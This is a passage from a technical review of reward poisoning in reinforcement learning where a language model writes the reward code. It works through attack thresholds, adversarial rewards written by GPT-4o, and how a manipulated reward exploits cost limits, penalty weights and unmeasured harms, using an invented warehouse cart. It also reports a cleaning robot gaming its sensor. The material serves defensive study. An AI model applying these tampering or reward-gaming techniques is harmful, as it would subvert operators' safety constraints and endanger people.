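*PCGRLLM* (2025) is the closest test with real reward code, but it had no attacker. GPT-4o wrote rewards for training an agent that designs game levels, and revised them over six rounds. With comments on the specific levels produced, accuracy rose from 0.009 to 0.427. With vague comments it rose from 0.301 to 0.398, and with none it fell from 0.380 to 0.287. The very different starting points suggest a lot of chance variation, and the final gap between specific and vague comments is small. Feedback does seem to affect the resulting reward, but the study tested unhelpful comments, which are very different from hostile ones.

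### Direct changes: how large they must be

Theorists call direct changes to rewards "reward poisoning". In the usual set-up, an attacker sits between the environment and the learner and changes each reward r_t to r_t + δ_t so that the learner adopts a target policy, π†. The attacker's budget limits either the size of each change or the total change over training.

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) study an attacker who can change the reward at each step by at most Δ. The learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The attacker can move any estimate by at most Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. By raising one action's estimate and lowering another's, the attacker can close a gap of at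 most 2Δ/(1 − γ). If the gap between the best and second-best actions is wider than that in every state, the learner still learns the optimal policy.

This gives the lowest of three thresholds. Let g be that smallest gap, and let G be the largest amount by which the best action beats the attacker's preferred action in any state:

Δ₁ = (1 − γ)g/2

Δ₂ = (1 − γ)G/2

Δ₃ = (1 + γ)G/2

Below Δ₁, the attack has no lasting effect on the policy. Below Δ₂, the attacker cannot impose the whole target policy, but the learner may still not settle on the best policy. Above Δ₃, the attacker can impose the target policy for all but a finite number of steps. If g and G are both 2 and γ is 0.9, Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.1 and Δ₃ is 1.9. The theorems don't determine what happens between Δ₂ and Δ₃, a range that widens as γ approaches 1.

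Attacks also differ in speed. If the change depends only on the current transition, an attack may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. An attacker who watches the learner's table and adapts can succeed in polynomial time, given a larger Δ and only a few states to control. Tampered reward code that stays the same throughout a training run would normally be the slower kind of attack, but a fast simulator gives it a great many steps.

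### An exact condition for linear problems

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for reward poisoning to be possible in linear Markov decision processes. In these, a feature vector φ(s, a) describes each pair of state s and action a. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, φ(s, a)·θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

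Here the budget covers the total change over T training episodes. A problem is attackable if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes while the total change grows more slowly than T. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero.

To test whether a problem is attackable, one looks for alternative weights θ† under which the target action beats every other action by a margin ε in every state the target policy visits. The weights must stay within a size limit and leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged. The problem is attackable if and only if the largest achievable ε is above zero. In that case the attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from π†, and the learner departs less and less often because doing so now earns less than following π†.

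Some problems are resistant to reward tampering because of the features that determine the reward. Suppose the kitchen arm makes a single choice between slow, medium and fast, and its reward is linear in speed. Fast earns the most reward if the weight on speed is positive, and slow does if it is negative, but no weight makes medium strictly best. An attacker who wants medium speed therefore cannot get it with only a little tampering.

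Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on learned linear models of three simulated control tasks. The goal of one attack was to make a two-legged runner go backwards. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases where the condition predicted vulnerability, depending on the task, and failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where it predicted resistance. The predictions apply to the linear models and are not guaranteed to hold for the original tasks.

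### Why small-change limits don't protect generated code

Limits on tampering make sense for an attacker who has narrow access or wants to stay unnoticed. For example, *When Critics Disagree* (2026) studies an attack that subtracts a bounded amount from a wireless controller's reward at a small share of training steps.

An attacker who controls generated code has no such limit and can replace the whole function. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the attacker can make Δ as large as they like, so it can always exceed Δ₃. The arm in the speed example is no longer protected either, because one new line of code can reward it for medium speed alone. The remaining restraint is the chance that somebody notices, but a large change may not stand out in a system that rewrites its own reward every round.

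### Rewards written to make another system fail

Replacing a reward function helps an attacker only if the new one can successfully train an agent. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can write harmful rewards that meet this condition. GPT-4o wrote rewards to train one agent to make another fail. The victim's policy was fixed, and the attacking agent could influence the victim only through its own actions in their shared environment.

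In a loop like Eureka's, GPT-4o wrote four candidate rewards in each of four rounds and also chose the best ones. In a sumo match between simulated humanoids, the final reward gave the attacker points for keeping its balance and for destabilising the opponent. This reward put more weight on aggression as the attacker won more often.

The generated rewards beat both earlier methods, which used fixed objectives, in all six environments (three physical contests and three highway driving tasks). Success rates ranged from 51% to 87%, 6 to 18 percentage points above the better of the two earlier methods. Extra training on the moments when the victim was most vulnerable raised the range to 54% to 91%.

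The researchers in this study openly asked for adversarial rewards, so no tampering was involved. The study shows that the reward-writing method itself works even when the aim is harmful, but it provides no evidence about how easily an outsider could trick a model into writing an adversarial reward.

### A defence that relies on a thrifty attacker

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to learn from a reward that an attacker has already poisoned. They assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the reward, measured by Euclidean distance, that puts the target policy ahead of every alternative by some margin ε, and they set no limit on the size of that change.

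Under that assumption, the attacker changes the rewards only until the target policy's return leads by exactly ε. The defender, who knows how the environment behaves, can find the target policy by optimising the poisoned reward, and then look for policies that differ from it in a single action and trail it by exactly ε. The attacker may have lowered the returns of these policies. The defender works out every true reward that could have led to the poisoned one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return across all of them. If the exact value of ε is unknown, an upper limit is enough.

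When the defender knows ε, the resulting policy is guaranteed to do at least as well under the true reward as under the poisoned one. In an example with four states in a chain, the defence policy scored 0.03 under the true reward, compared with 0.34 for the best possible policy. Banihashem and colleagues describe the defence policy's score as a significant improvement on the attacker's target policy.

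The defence depends on the poisoned reward still containing information about the original. If an attacker replaces the whole function, the smallest-change assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds. A fixed cost constraint does not need this assumption, but it is not designed to recover the original reward.

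## A warehouse cart: how a manipulated reward uses the cost limit

This section uses a small example to calculate how much room a fixed cost constraint leaves for a manipulated reward. The warehouse cart and all its numbers are invented. The calculations assume that training finds the best policy the limit allows, although real training algorithms often don't.

### Three routes

A driverless cart carries boxes from storage racks to a loading dock. Route A follows an empty corridor. Route B cuts through the packing area, where the cart often has to stop for people. The operator's cost function counts a near miss each time the cameras record the cart within half a metre of somebody. A trip by Route A has no near misses, and a trip by Route B has ten. The unmanipulated reward, which matches what the operator wants, is 10 for a trip by A and 9 for a trip by B. The cost limit d is 2 near misses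 per trip, averaged over many trips.

A policy trained on the honest reward always takes A. Its expected cost is 0, so it leaves a slack of 2.

Now somebody changes the reward for B to 20, while the reward for A stays at 10. Without the limit, the cart would take B every time. If it takes B on a share p of its trips, it averages a reward of 10 + 10p and 10p near misses per trip, so the limit requires 10p ≤ 2. The best allowed policy therefore takes B on 20% of trips and has an expected cost of exactly 2. With d = 0.5, the share would be 5%.

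A cost limit of d = 2 prevents four out of five near misses that would occur with no limit. People in the packing area still face two near misses per trip, while the honest policy would cause none. An operator who tracked only the honest reward would hardly notice the difference, because that reward falls from 10 to 9.8.

Route C leaves the building and crosses a public footpath. It is slow, so its honest reward is only 2. The cart has eight near misses with pedestrians per trip, but no camera covers the path, so the cost function returns 0. If the manipulated reward pays 20 for C and at most 10 for the other routes, the cart takes C on every trip. The cost limit would not change this even if d were lowered to 0.

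### Why slack understates the attacker's room

The slack and the limit are both 2 in this example because the honest policy has no cost. Most real tasks can't be done without some cost. Suppose 15% of the trips are deliveries to the packing benches, which the cart can reach only through the packing area, at a cost of 10 per trip. The honest policy then has an expected cost of 1.5 and a slack of 0.5.

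The slack of 0.5 in the cost limit allows one needless pass through the packing area in every 20 trips, but an attacker can cause more by also setting the reward for bench deliveries to 0. If the reward for an ordinary trip by B is 20, the best allowed policy then leaves all the bench parcels at the racks and uses the entire limit on ordinary trips. The cart drives through the packing area needlessly on 20% of all trips, four times as many as the slack alone would allow.

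### The general form: a linear programme

The same reasoning applies to a machine that takes thousands of steps, once the share of trips by each route becomes a share of time spent on each action. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the occupancy measure of a policy π as

ρ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)

This is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a. The shares add up to 1. The expected return is the average reward under these shares, divided by 1 − γ:

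J_R(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s, a) r(s, a)

Replacing r with c gives the expected cost. Both are linear in ρ, so finding the best allowed policy becomes a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the objective and all the conditions are linear:

maximise Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ_{s,a} ρ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d
- Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every state s
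- ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The middle equation requires the time spent in a state to match how often the machine starts there or arrives there. Dividing a solution's ρ(s, a) by its total for state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state. Kushwaha and colleagues present the same programme in their survey but leave out the factor 1 − γ multiplying d. With γ = 0.99, that omission would make the limit a hundred times looser.

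The reward appears only in the objective, so changing it does not change the feasible set. With finitely many states and actions, this set is a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and a linear objective always has a maximum at a corner. Someone who controls the reward can therefore choose which of these fixed corners the policy ends up at.

The cart makes one decision per trip, so its occupancy measure is the share of trips it takes by each route. The set of feasible shares has four corners. Harm here means all near misses, recorded or not.

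| Policy | Recorded cost per trip | Harm per trip | Rewards for A, B and C that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 10, 9, 2 (honest) |
| A on 80%, B on 20% | 2 | 2 | 10, 20, 2 |
| Always C | 0 | 8 | 10, 9, 20 |
| C on 80%, B on 20% | 2 | 8.4 | 10, 20, 15 |

### When the best policy uses the full limit

The cart's cost of exactly 2 under the manipulated reward is an instance of a theorem that Fan and colleagues proved for problems with finitely many states and actions, in which at least one policy meets the limit. If every policy that maximises the reward when the limit is ignored would break the limit, then every optimal policy under the limit has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit, d.

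The proof works by mixing policies. A cart policy that takes B on 10% of trips has a cost of 1 and a manipulated reward of 11, while always taking B costs 10 and earns 20. Following the first policy on eight trips out of nine and taking B on the ninth costs (8 × 1 + 10)/9 = 2 and earns (8 × 11 + 20)/9 = 12. This mixture meets the limit of 2 and earns more, so the first policy is not the best allowed. The same argument applies to any policy whose cost is below the limit, because mixing in a small enough share of the policy that would be best without the limit raises the reward and keeps the cost within the limit.

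The theorem does not apply when the option with the highest reward overall already meets the cost limit, as is the case for both the honest reward and the reward for C. Recorded cost is therefore a poor sign of tampering. A cart may reach the limit just because its honest task is demanding, and one that crosses the footpath on every trip may still have a recorded cost of 0.

Fan and colleagues also derived how much reward changes per unit of cost when a policy still below its cost limit takes on a small amount of extra cost. This rate is ⟨g_R, g_C⟩/‖g_C‖², where g_R and g_C are the gradients of expected reward and expected cost, the directions in which small changes to the policy raise each one fastest. Raising the share of B by one percentage point adds 0.1 to both the cart's cost and its manipulated reward, a rate of 1. The same change lowers the honest reward by 0.01, so optimising the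 honest reward does not favour it.

Their training method pushes the cost towards d from below as well as from above. On a simulated navigation task, it earned more reward than two other algorithms, which both stayed well inside the limit. The push is useful when the best policy lies at the limit. However, their proof that the cost converges to d does not require the reward to favour the extra cost, so even with an untampered reward, the cart would end up taking B on a fifth of its trips.

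### How much harm the limit rules out

Let h(s, a) be the harm done by action a in state s, whether or not the cost function counts it, and let J_H be its expected discounted total. If there is a number κ such that h(s, a) ≤ κc(s, a) for every state and action, then weighting both sides by the occupancy measure and adding up gives

J_H(π) ≤ κJ_C(π) ≤ κd

for every policy that meets the limit. The bound holds for any reward, however anyone obtained or altered it.

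With only routes A and B available, the cameras record every near miss, so κ = 1 and harm is at most 2 per trip. Partial undercounting raises this bound but keeps it finite. If the cameras recorded only half of the near misses in the packing area, so that 10 recorded meant 20 real ones, κ would be 2 and the bound would be 4. The cart could reach this bound by taking B on 20% of trips.

Route C removes the guarantee, because no κ satisfies 8 ≤ κ × 0. The operator then has to find the largest J_H over the whole feasible set by solving the linear programme with h in place of r. For the cart, this maximum is 8.4 (last row of the table), compared with 10 if there were no limit and the cart always took B. With this one unmeasured route available, the limit therefore reduces the worst case by only 16%, and even setting d to 0 would leave a worst case of 8.

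Lowering d therefore helps less with this cart than putting a camera on the footpath. A camera that recorded the eight near misses would return κ to 1 and reduce the worst case to 2. But the operator can calculate the worst case of 8.4 only after learning about route C. In practice, the guarantee depends on the cost function missing nothing important, which a proof about the optimiser cannot establish.

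### Penalties and the size of the reward

Suppose the operator subtracts a penalty of λ per near miss instead of setting a limit. Under the manipulated reward, B scores 20 − 10λ and A scores 10, so B scores higher whenever λ is below 1. Choosing λ = 5 would prevent this. But if the attacker multiplies the whole reward by 1,000, B scores 20,000 − 10λ and A scores 10,000, so B scores higher whenever λ is below 1,000, and a penalty of 5 is negligible.

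The best policy under the limit stays the same, as with the kitchen arm, and the cart still takes B on 20% of trips. A reward of a million for B alone would have no greater effect.

Penalty weights are also slow to tune. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, replicated an example in which it took seven training runs to find a weight that left a neural network with about half its parameters. A single run of Eureka produces up to 80 reward functions, and each might need its own weight. Ramirez et al. also point out that someone can relax a requirement by lowering its weight and pass this off as routine tuning, whereas raising a limit is a visible change. They accept penalties for soft preferences and acknowledge that a constraint met during training may not hold on new data.

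No penalty weight makes the 20% mixture score higher than every other choice. The cart always takes B when λ is just below 1 and always takes A when it is just above. At exactly 1, every mixture of the two routes scores the same. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol robot with the same problem. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. It can meet these requirements by choosing between its permitted moves with a coin toss, but no fixed weighting of the three goals can guarantee that it learns to meet them.

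A Lagrange multiplier, which training raises or lowers according to the cost, does not automatically solve this. For the cart, the multiplier would stay near 1, and the policy would switch between always taking B in about one round in five and always taking A in the others. The average would be right, but a policy saved during a B round would take B on every trip after deployment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues therefore train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input, and they keep updating the multiplier while the robot works. This requires the robot to keep measuring its cost after deployment.

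Another solution is to mix policies explicitly. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026) study a supervisor that picks one ready-made controller for each episode, much as the cart picks a route. Their algorithm looks for the smallest weight that brings the estimated cost within the limit. If the cost jumps past the limit at that weight, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump so that the estimated cost equals the limit. For the cart, this gives B a share of 20%.

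Large rewards can still leave the policy over the cost limit if training ends too soon. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 × (J_C − d) in each round, which is 0.8 while the cart always takes B. With the original reward, the multiplier has to pass 1, which takes two rounds, but if the attacker has multiplied the reward by 1,000, it has to pass 1,000, which takes about 1,250 rounds. If training stops at round 500, the finished policy takes B on every trip, even though neither the cost function nor the limit has changed.

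Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, tested a milder form of this effect, with no attacker. They trained a simulated robot to navigate around hazards with its rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Training differed greatly among the three runs, and with the largest rewards the multiplier was still short of its final level when the run ended. When they rescaled the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient, the three runs became nearly identical. An operator who cannot trust the scale of a generated reward should use a correction of this kind.

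### When the reward changes in every episode

An attacker may also keep changing the reward while the machine learns. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) assume that an adversary chooses new losses (rewards with the sign reversed) for every episode. The costs come from a fixed distribution that the adversary cannot influence. This setting resembles a manipulated reward with a fixed constraint, but it is purely theoretical and has finitely many states and actions.

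The learner does not know the costs in advance, but it needs one policy that is certain to stay below the limit. Stradi and colleagues suggest that a "do-nothing" policy is often available. In each episode, their algorithm makes a cautious estimate w of the expected cost of the policy it would like to try. If w is above d, it runs the safe policy instead with probability

(w − d)/(w − β)

where β is an upper bound on the safe policy's cost. Suppose the cart's safe policy is to take A, so that β = 0, and the adversary's losses favour B, with w = 10. The probability is then (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8, which again leaves 20% of trips for B. Early in training, when the algorithm knows less, w might be 40, and the cart would try B on only 5% of trips.

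Stradi and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, including those early in training. Weaker guarantees limit only the total over all episodes, so low costs in some can offset excesses in others. They point out that avoiding a collision today does not undo a crash yesterday. Their algorithm also learns to do nearly as well on the adversary's losses as the best fixed policy within the limit. The people in the packing area are therefore protected up to the limit, but the cart still learns the manipulated task instead of the intended one.

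### Rare trips with a very high cost

An expected limit of 2 also permits a cost of 100 on 2% of trips. Suppose the manipulated reward gives 1,000 for driving back and forth through the packing area until the cart has had 100 near misses. Such a trip earns 990 more than taking A, or 9.9 per near miss. Taking B earns only 1 extra per near miss. The highest-reward policy within the limit therefore uses the whole limit on the worst behaviour, on one trip in 50, and takes A on the other 49.

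The bound κd still holds, but κ may have to be larger. If 100 near misses in one trip do as much harm as 1,000 spread over many trips, κ rises from 1 to 10 and the bound from 2 to 20.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured such rare costs using conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with ordinary rewards and a limit of 25 on expected cost. CVaR was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on expected cost, so the mean did not hide all of the excess. But one algorithm had a mean cost of 19, below the limit, and a CVaR of 139.

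An operator can put the limit on CVaR instead, as *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does for a mobile robot. If the average cost of the cart's worst tenth of trips may be at most 2, the share of trips by B falls from 20% to 2%, and the share with 100 near misses falls from 2% to 0.2%. As long as fewer than one trip in ten has any cost, this has the same effect as dividing the limit on expected cost by ten. Very high-cost trips become rarer but remain possible, and a check on each action can rule them out.

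Negative costs make averaging more dangerous. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in language model training. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, their average is below a limit of 0, although the second response is unsafe. Suppose the warehouse operator gave route A a cost of −5 as a bonus for keeping away from people. The constraint would become 10p − 5(1 − p) ≤ 2, and a cart following the manipulated reward could go through the packing area on 47% of trips instead of 20%. Peng and colleagues count every negative cost as 0, and a fixed constraint should do the same.

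### Choosing the limit

If the cart has no bench deliveries, the operator can set d to 0 and lose nothing, because the honest policy never uses route B. This stops a manipulated reward from using B at all. The usual objection to very tight limits is that they can make the honest task impossible, and the version with bench deliveries shows how:

| Limit d | Bench deliveries the honest policy can make | Trips a manipulated reward can needlessly send by B |
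|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0% |
| 0.5 | one in three | 5% |
| 1.5 | all | 15% |
| 2 | all | 20% |
| 5 | all | 50% |

Any limit that lets the honest policy do its full task also leaves an attacker at least 15% of trips. Raising the limit above 1.5 helps only the attacker.

A tight limit hurts performance on some honest tasks much more than on others. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training one standard algorithm with a limit of 5 instead of 25 reduced its mean cost in all 22 simulated environments. On two running tasks, with a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "cheetah", the return fell by less than 2%, but on the 16 navigation tasks the algorithm never met the limit of 5. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on a navigation task, and the return dropped towards zero before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit. They suggest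 that the hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, like the cart's packing area. These failures may partly reflect weak algorithms, so they do not prove that no policy could do the task within the limit.

The operator can avoid some of this trade-off by splitting the cost in two, with a limit of 1.5 for near misses on bench deliveries and a limit of 0 for near misses on all other trips. A manipulated reward could then no longer shift cost from useful trips to useless ones. It could still make the cart neglect the benches, because a cost limit cannot force the cart to deliver anything. A required minimum number of deliveries could do that, but as with a cost limit, the language model must not be able to change it.

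The operator can estimate the cost that the honest task needs by training a policy on a hand-written reward they trust and measuring its cost over many trips. The limit should be somewhat higher than this estimate, partly because the estimate is uncertain and partly because a very small margin slows learning. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) proves bounds on this slowdown for learners that must respect the limit from the first episode. Let m be the margin by which the initial safe policy stays below the limit, and ρ the largest margin any policy can achieve. The paper's algorithm needs on the order of 1/(mρ) episodes to find a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2, and no safe algorithm can avoid an early loss of about that size. If both margins shrink to a tenth, this phase takes about 100 times as long.

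## A cleaning robot and a robot arm: fixed penalties on flawed rewards

The warehouse cart's behaviour was calculated by assuming that training works perfectly. Two experiments from 2026 trained actual policies on a flawed reward combined with a cost that the researchers wrote separately. One used a simulated cleaning robot with a hand-written reward, and the other used a simulated robot arm with rewards written by GPT-4o. In both, the researchers subtracted the cost from the reward at a fixed weight and never enforced a limit on it, so the results are about penalties. Neither experiment included an attacker.

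### Dirt that the sensor can't see

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined an office robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess. Such a robot might switch off its camera or cover the mess with something opaque. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small version of this problem and trained agents on it.

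The robot moves on a grid that contains four units of dirt and a bin, and it can carry one unit at a time. The owner wants the dirt in the bin, so the true reward is the number of units delivered. The training reward comes from a cheap sensor that registers dirt as gone once it is out of sight, so the robot can also earn reward by covering a unit, or by picking one up and never delivering it, which Osei calls abandonment.

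Osei first trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each action, on the sensor reward alone. This agent scored 23 on the sensor reward, but its true score was 0. A second agent received the sensor reward minus a fixed multiple of a cost that counts the units covered or abandoned. It also scored 23 on the sensor reward but delivered two of the four units and covered none.

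The score of 23 overstates how well the first agent gamed the sensor. According to the paper's totals, the agent gained only 2 during the run, so the sensor must have read 21 out of a possible 25 before the robot moved. The agent got two units out of sight without delivering them and left the other two where they were.

### The identity and the bound

Each unit that disappears from the sensor's view does so in exactly one of three ways. Let D be the number of units delivered in a run, H the number covered and B the number abandoned. Counted as gains over the run,

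proxy = D + H + B

true = D

cost = H + B

and therefore

proxy = true + cost

Now suppose a hard cap prevents the cost from exceeding K in any run. Then

true = proxy − cost ≥ proxy − K

If the sensor registers a gain of 4 and K is 1, the robot has delivered at least 3 units. This is true of every run, whereas a limit on expected cost would guarantee it only on average.

The choice of K matters a lot with only four units of dirt. The first agent had a proxy gain of 2 and a cost of 2. A cap of K = 2 would have allowed its full exploit, and the bound would have guaranteed only a true reward of at least 0. A cap of 1 would have allowed half the exploit. The obvious choice is 0, because a robot that delivers everything it picks up has no cost. With K = 0, the sensor reward equals the true reward, so the flaw in the sensor no longer matters.

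The bound is less useful against a manipulated reward, because it guarantees cleaning only in proportion to what the sensor registers. If someone replaces the sensor reward with a reward for driving in circles, the robot may pick nothing up. Proxy, cost and true reward are then all 0, and the bound still holds. Like the cart's limit, the cap can't make the robot do its job. It also misses unmeasured harm, such as the vase a robot knocks over to work faster in Amodei and colleagues' example.

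The same algebra explains what Osei's fixed penalty does. With a weight of λ, the agent's total is

proxy − λ × cost = true + (1 − λ) × cost

Hiding dirt still increases the total reward if λ is below 1, and decreases it if λ is above 1. At exactly 1, the total equals the true reward. As with the cart, multiplying the sensor reward by more than λ means that hiding dirt increases the total again.

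This also means that Osei's cost contains all the information the sensor lacks. An operator who can count every covered and abandoned unit can calculate the true reward by subtraction and train on that directly. Operators usually rely on a cheap sensor because they don't have such a count. Osei's experiment is therefore best read as showing what an ideal cost function would achieve, and most operators will have to use a worse one.

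### Could a robot keep to the cap?

Osei suggests enforcing a hard cap by blocking actions or by ending the run once the robot has used up its budget, but did not train an agent under such a cap. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) blocks actions for mobile-phone base stations with fixed energy budgets. A station must stay inactive once it has too little energy left for another step of operation. The block applies only after training, because violations during training help the policy learn.

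*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) uses the same technique and assumes that the machine always has a zero-cost action available. It treats collision avoidance and similar requirements separately, because whether an action leads to a collision depends on what happens afterwards.

Covering dirt is easy to cap because the program can disable the cover action after K uses, and the robot can always do something else. Abandonment is harder to block because a unit of dirt the robot is holding may still reach the bin. If dirt held at the end of a run counts as abandoned, ending the run early could push the cost over the cap. To enforce a strict cap, the program would have to reserve part of the budget at every pick-up or forbid pick-ups that leave too little time to reach the bin. With K = 0 there is no budget to reserve, so the program could only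 forbid those pick-ups.

The policy also needs the remaining budget as an input, since the best action with one permitted cover left may differ from the best action with none. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes several methods that add it to the state. One of them, Sauté RL, aims to keep the cost within budget in practically every run, not just on average.

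### How much the gridworld result supports

The identity follows from counting, so it doesn't need experimental support. The comparison between the two agents is weak because the agent with the cost also learned from demonstrations and trained for 800 episodes, against 500 for the agent without it. Either difference could explain some of the improvement. A sensor-only agent with the same demonstrations and 800 episodes would have made the comparison fair, but Osei doesn't report one.

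The published figures are also inconsistent. Both agents start from the same layout and end with a sensor score of 23, so their proxy gains should be equal, but the paper gives 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second. It also gives the second agent a cost of 1. Since that agent covered nothing, it must have picked up a unit and failed to deliver it, but Osei writes that its final policy contained no abandonment. If its proxy gain were 2, its cost would be 0 and Osei's claim would be correct. Both sets of figures are consistent with the agent delivering two units.

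Osei attributes the undelivered dirt to poor navigation, because the robot tends to move back and forth near the edges of the grid. All training and testing used a single layout, so an agent could do well by learning one route. The identity also depends on the design of this world. If the robot could carry several units, or one action could both help and hinder the real task, the three outcomes might overlap and the sum would no longer be exact.

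### GPT-4o rewards for a robot arm

Two students tested penalties on generated rewards in a final project for Stanford's 2026 course *CS 224R Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for which reports were due on 8 June. The report's footer is dated 2025, but the report cites a paper from July 2025, after that year's spring course had ended. The students had modest computing resources, so their figures deserve less confidence than those of a larger study.

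The students used the simulated Fetch arm, which *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) introduced as a benchmark. In the pick-and-place task, the arm has to grasp a box and move it to a point on the table or in the air. In the sliding task, the target is out of reach on a long, slippery table, so the arm has to hit a puck with the right force for it to slide there and stop. Both tasks allow an error of 5 centimetres. The arm receives 25 commands a second, each with three numbers for the gripper's movement and one for opening or closing its fingers.

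GPT-4o first wrote one reward for each task without revising it. For pick-and-place, the reward was 1 when the box was within 5 centimetres of the target, and minus the distance otherwise. For sliding, it was minus the distance, minus a small penalty for large commands, with no bonus for success. Without that penalty, a puck that stops 6 centimetres from the target earns −0.06 per step and one that stops 4 centimetres away earns −0.04. Only the second is a success, but the rewards differ by just 0.02 per step.

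The students also had GPT-4o refine the rewards in a loop like Eureka's. They trained each policy for 500,000 steps, tested it on 100 episodes and reported four measures. Success is the share of episodes in which the arm completes the task. Alignment is the correlation between an episode's total reward and its success. An action violation is a step where the command exceeds a size threshold, and a jerk violation is a step where the command differs too much from the previous one.

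Refinement helped most on the sliding task, where success rose from 14% to 64% and alignment from 0.28 to 0.87. Action violations fell from 15.6% of steps to 11.9%, but jerk violations rose from 8.8% to 14.3%. On pick-and-place, success rose from 37% to 52% and alignment from 0.88 to 0.96. Action violations fell from 34.1% to 15.5% and jerk violations from 31.8% to 24.4%. The generated rewards therefore mostly described the task well but contained little about how the arm should move.

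### Adding penalties for rough movement

The students then subtracted their own penalties from the generated reward. For each measured quantity v_i with a threshold τ_i, the new reward was

r_safe = r_LLM − c Σ_i max(0, v_i − τ_i)²

The quantities included command size, jerk and signs of rough handling such as drops and slams against the table. The main results use a weight of c = 1.

This worked well on the sliding task. The success rate was 62%, within chance variation of the earlier 64%. Action violations fell from 11.9% to 2.9%, and jerk violations from 14.3% to 4.8%. Alignment fell slightly, to 0.82.

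On pick-and-place, success fell from 52% to 3%. Jerk violations dropped to 0.1%, but action violations rose from 15.5% to 59.2%, even though the penalty was meant to discourage them. Alignment was 0.99, the highest in the study, because the few successful episodes earned more reward than the failures. High alignment therefore does not guarantee that an agent will learn the task.

Large commands on most steps, with hardly any change between them, suggest that the arm keeps pushing in one direction. The penalty may have encouraged this because it grows with the square of the excess, whereas the violation rate counts every violation equally. A hundred steps that exceed the threshold by 0.05 add 0.25 to the penalty, the same as a single step that exceeds it by 0.5. A policy can therefore keep the penalty low while exceeding the threshold on most steps. A cost function that counted violations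 would not allow this.

The students also tried two methods without safety penalties. One trained on the lowest of three generated rewards at each step. On pick-and-place, it reached 4% success with an alignment of 0.97, 6.4% action violations and no jerk violations. On sliding, it reached 52% success with an alignment of 0.79, 7.1% action violations and 9.5% jerk violations.

The other method penalized the policy for departing from a reference policy, which the students had trained on a plain success signal. Pick-and-place success rose to 93%, the best result on that task, but jerk violations also rose to their highest rate, 57.5%. Alignment fell to 0.72, and action violations rose to 23.3%. On sliding, the method had 58% success, an alignment of 0.87, action violations of 2.2% and jerk violations of 9.9%.

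### Why pick-and-place collapsed

The students suggest that grasping and lifting need repeated contact and quick corrections, which the penalties discourage. If so, the penalties would conflict with the task itself, as a cost limit of 0 would for a cart that has to make bench deliveries.

But the collapse may have more to do with the order of training. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, trained simulated arms on four manipulation tasks, including picking up a cube, with penalties for jerk, effort and abrupt commands. With the penalties in place from the start, the arms succeeded 62.1% of the time. When training began with the task reward alone and phased in the penalties after progress had levelled off, success rose to 97.6%. The final reward was the same in both cases, so the tasks were still achievable with the penalties. Applying the penalties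 from the start interfered with the clumsy early attempts through which an arm learns to grasp objects.

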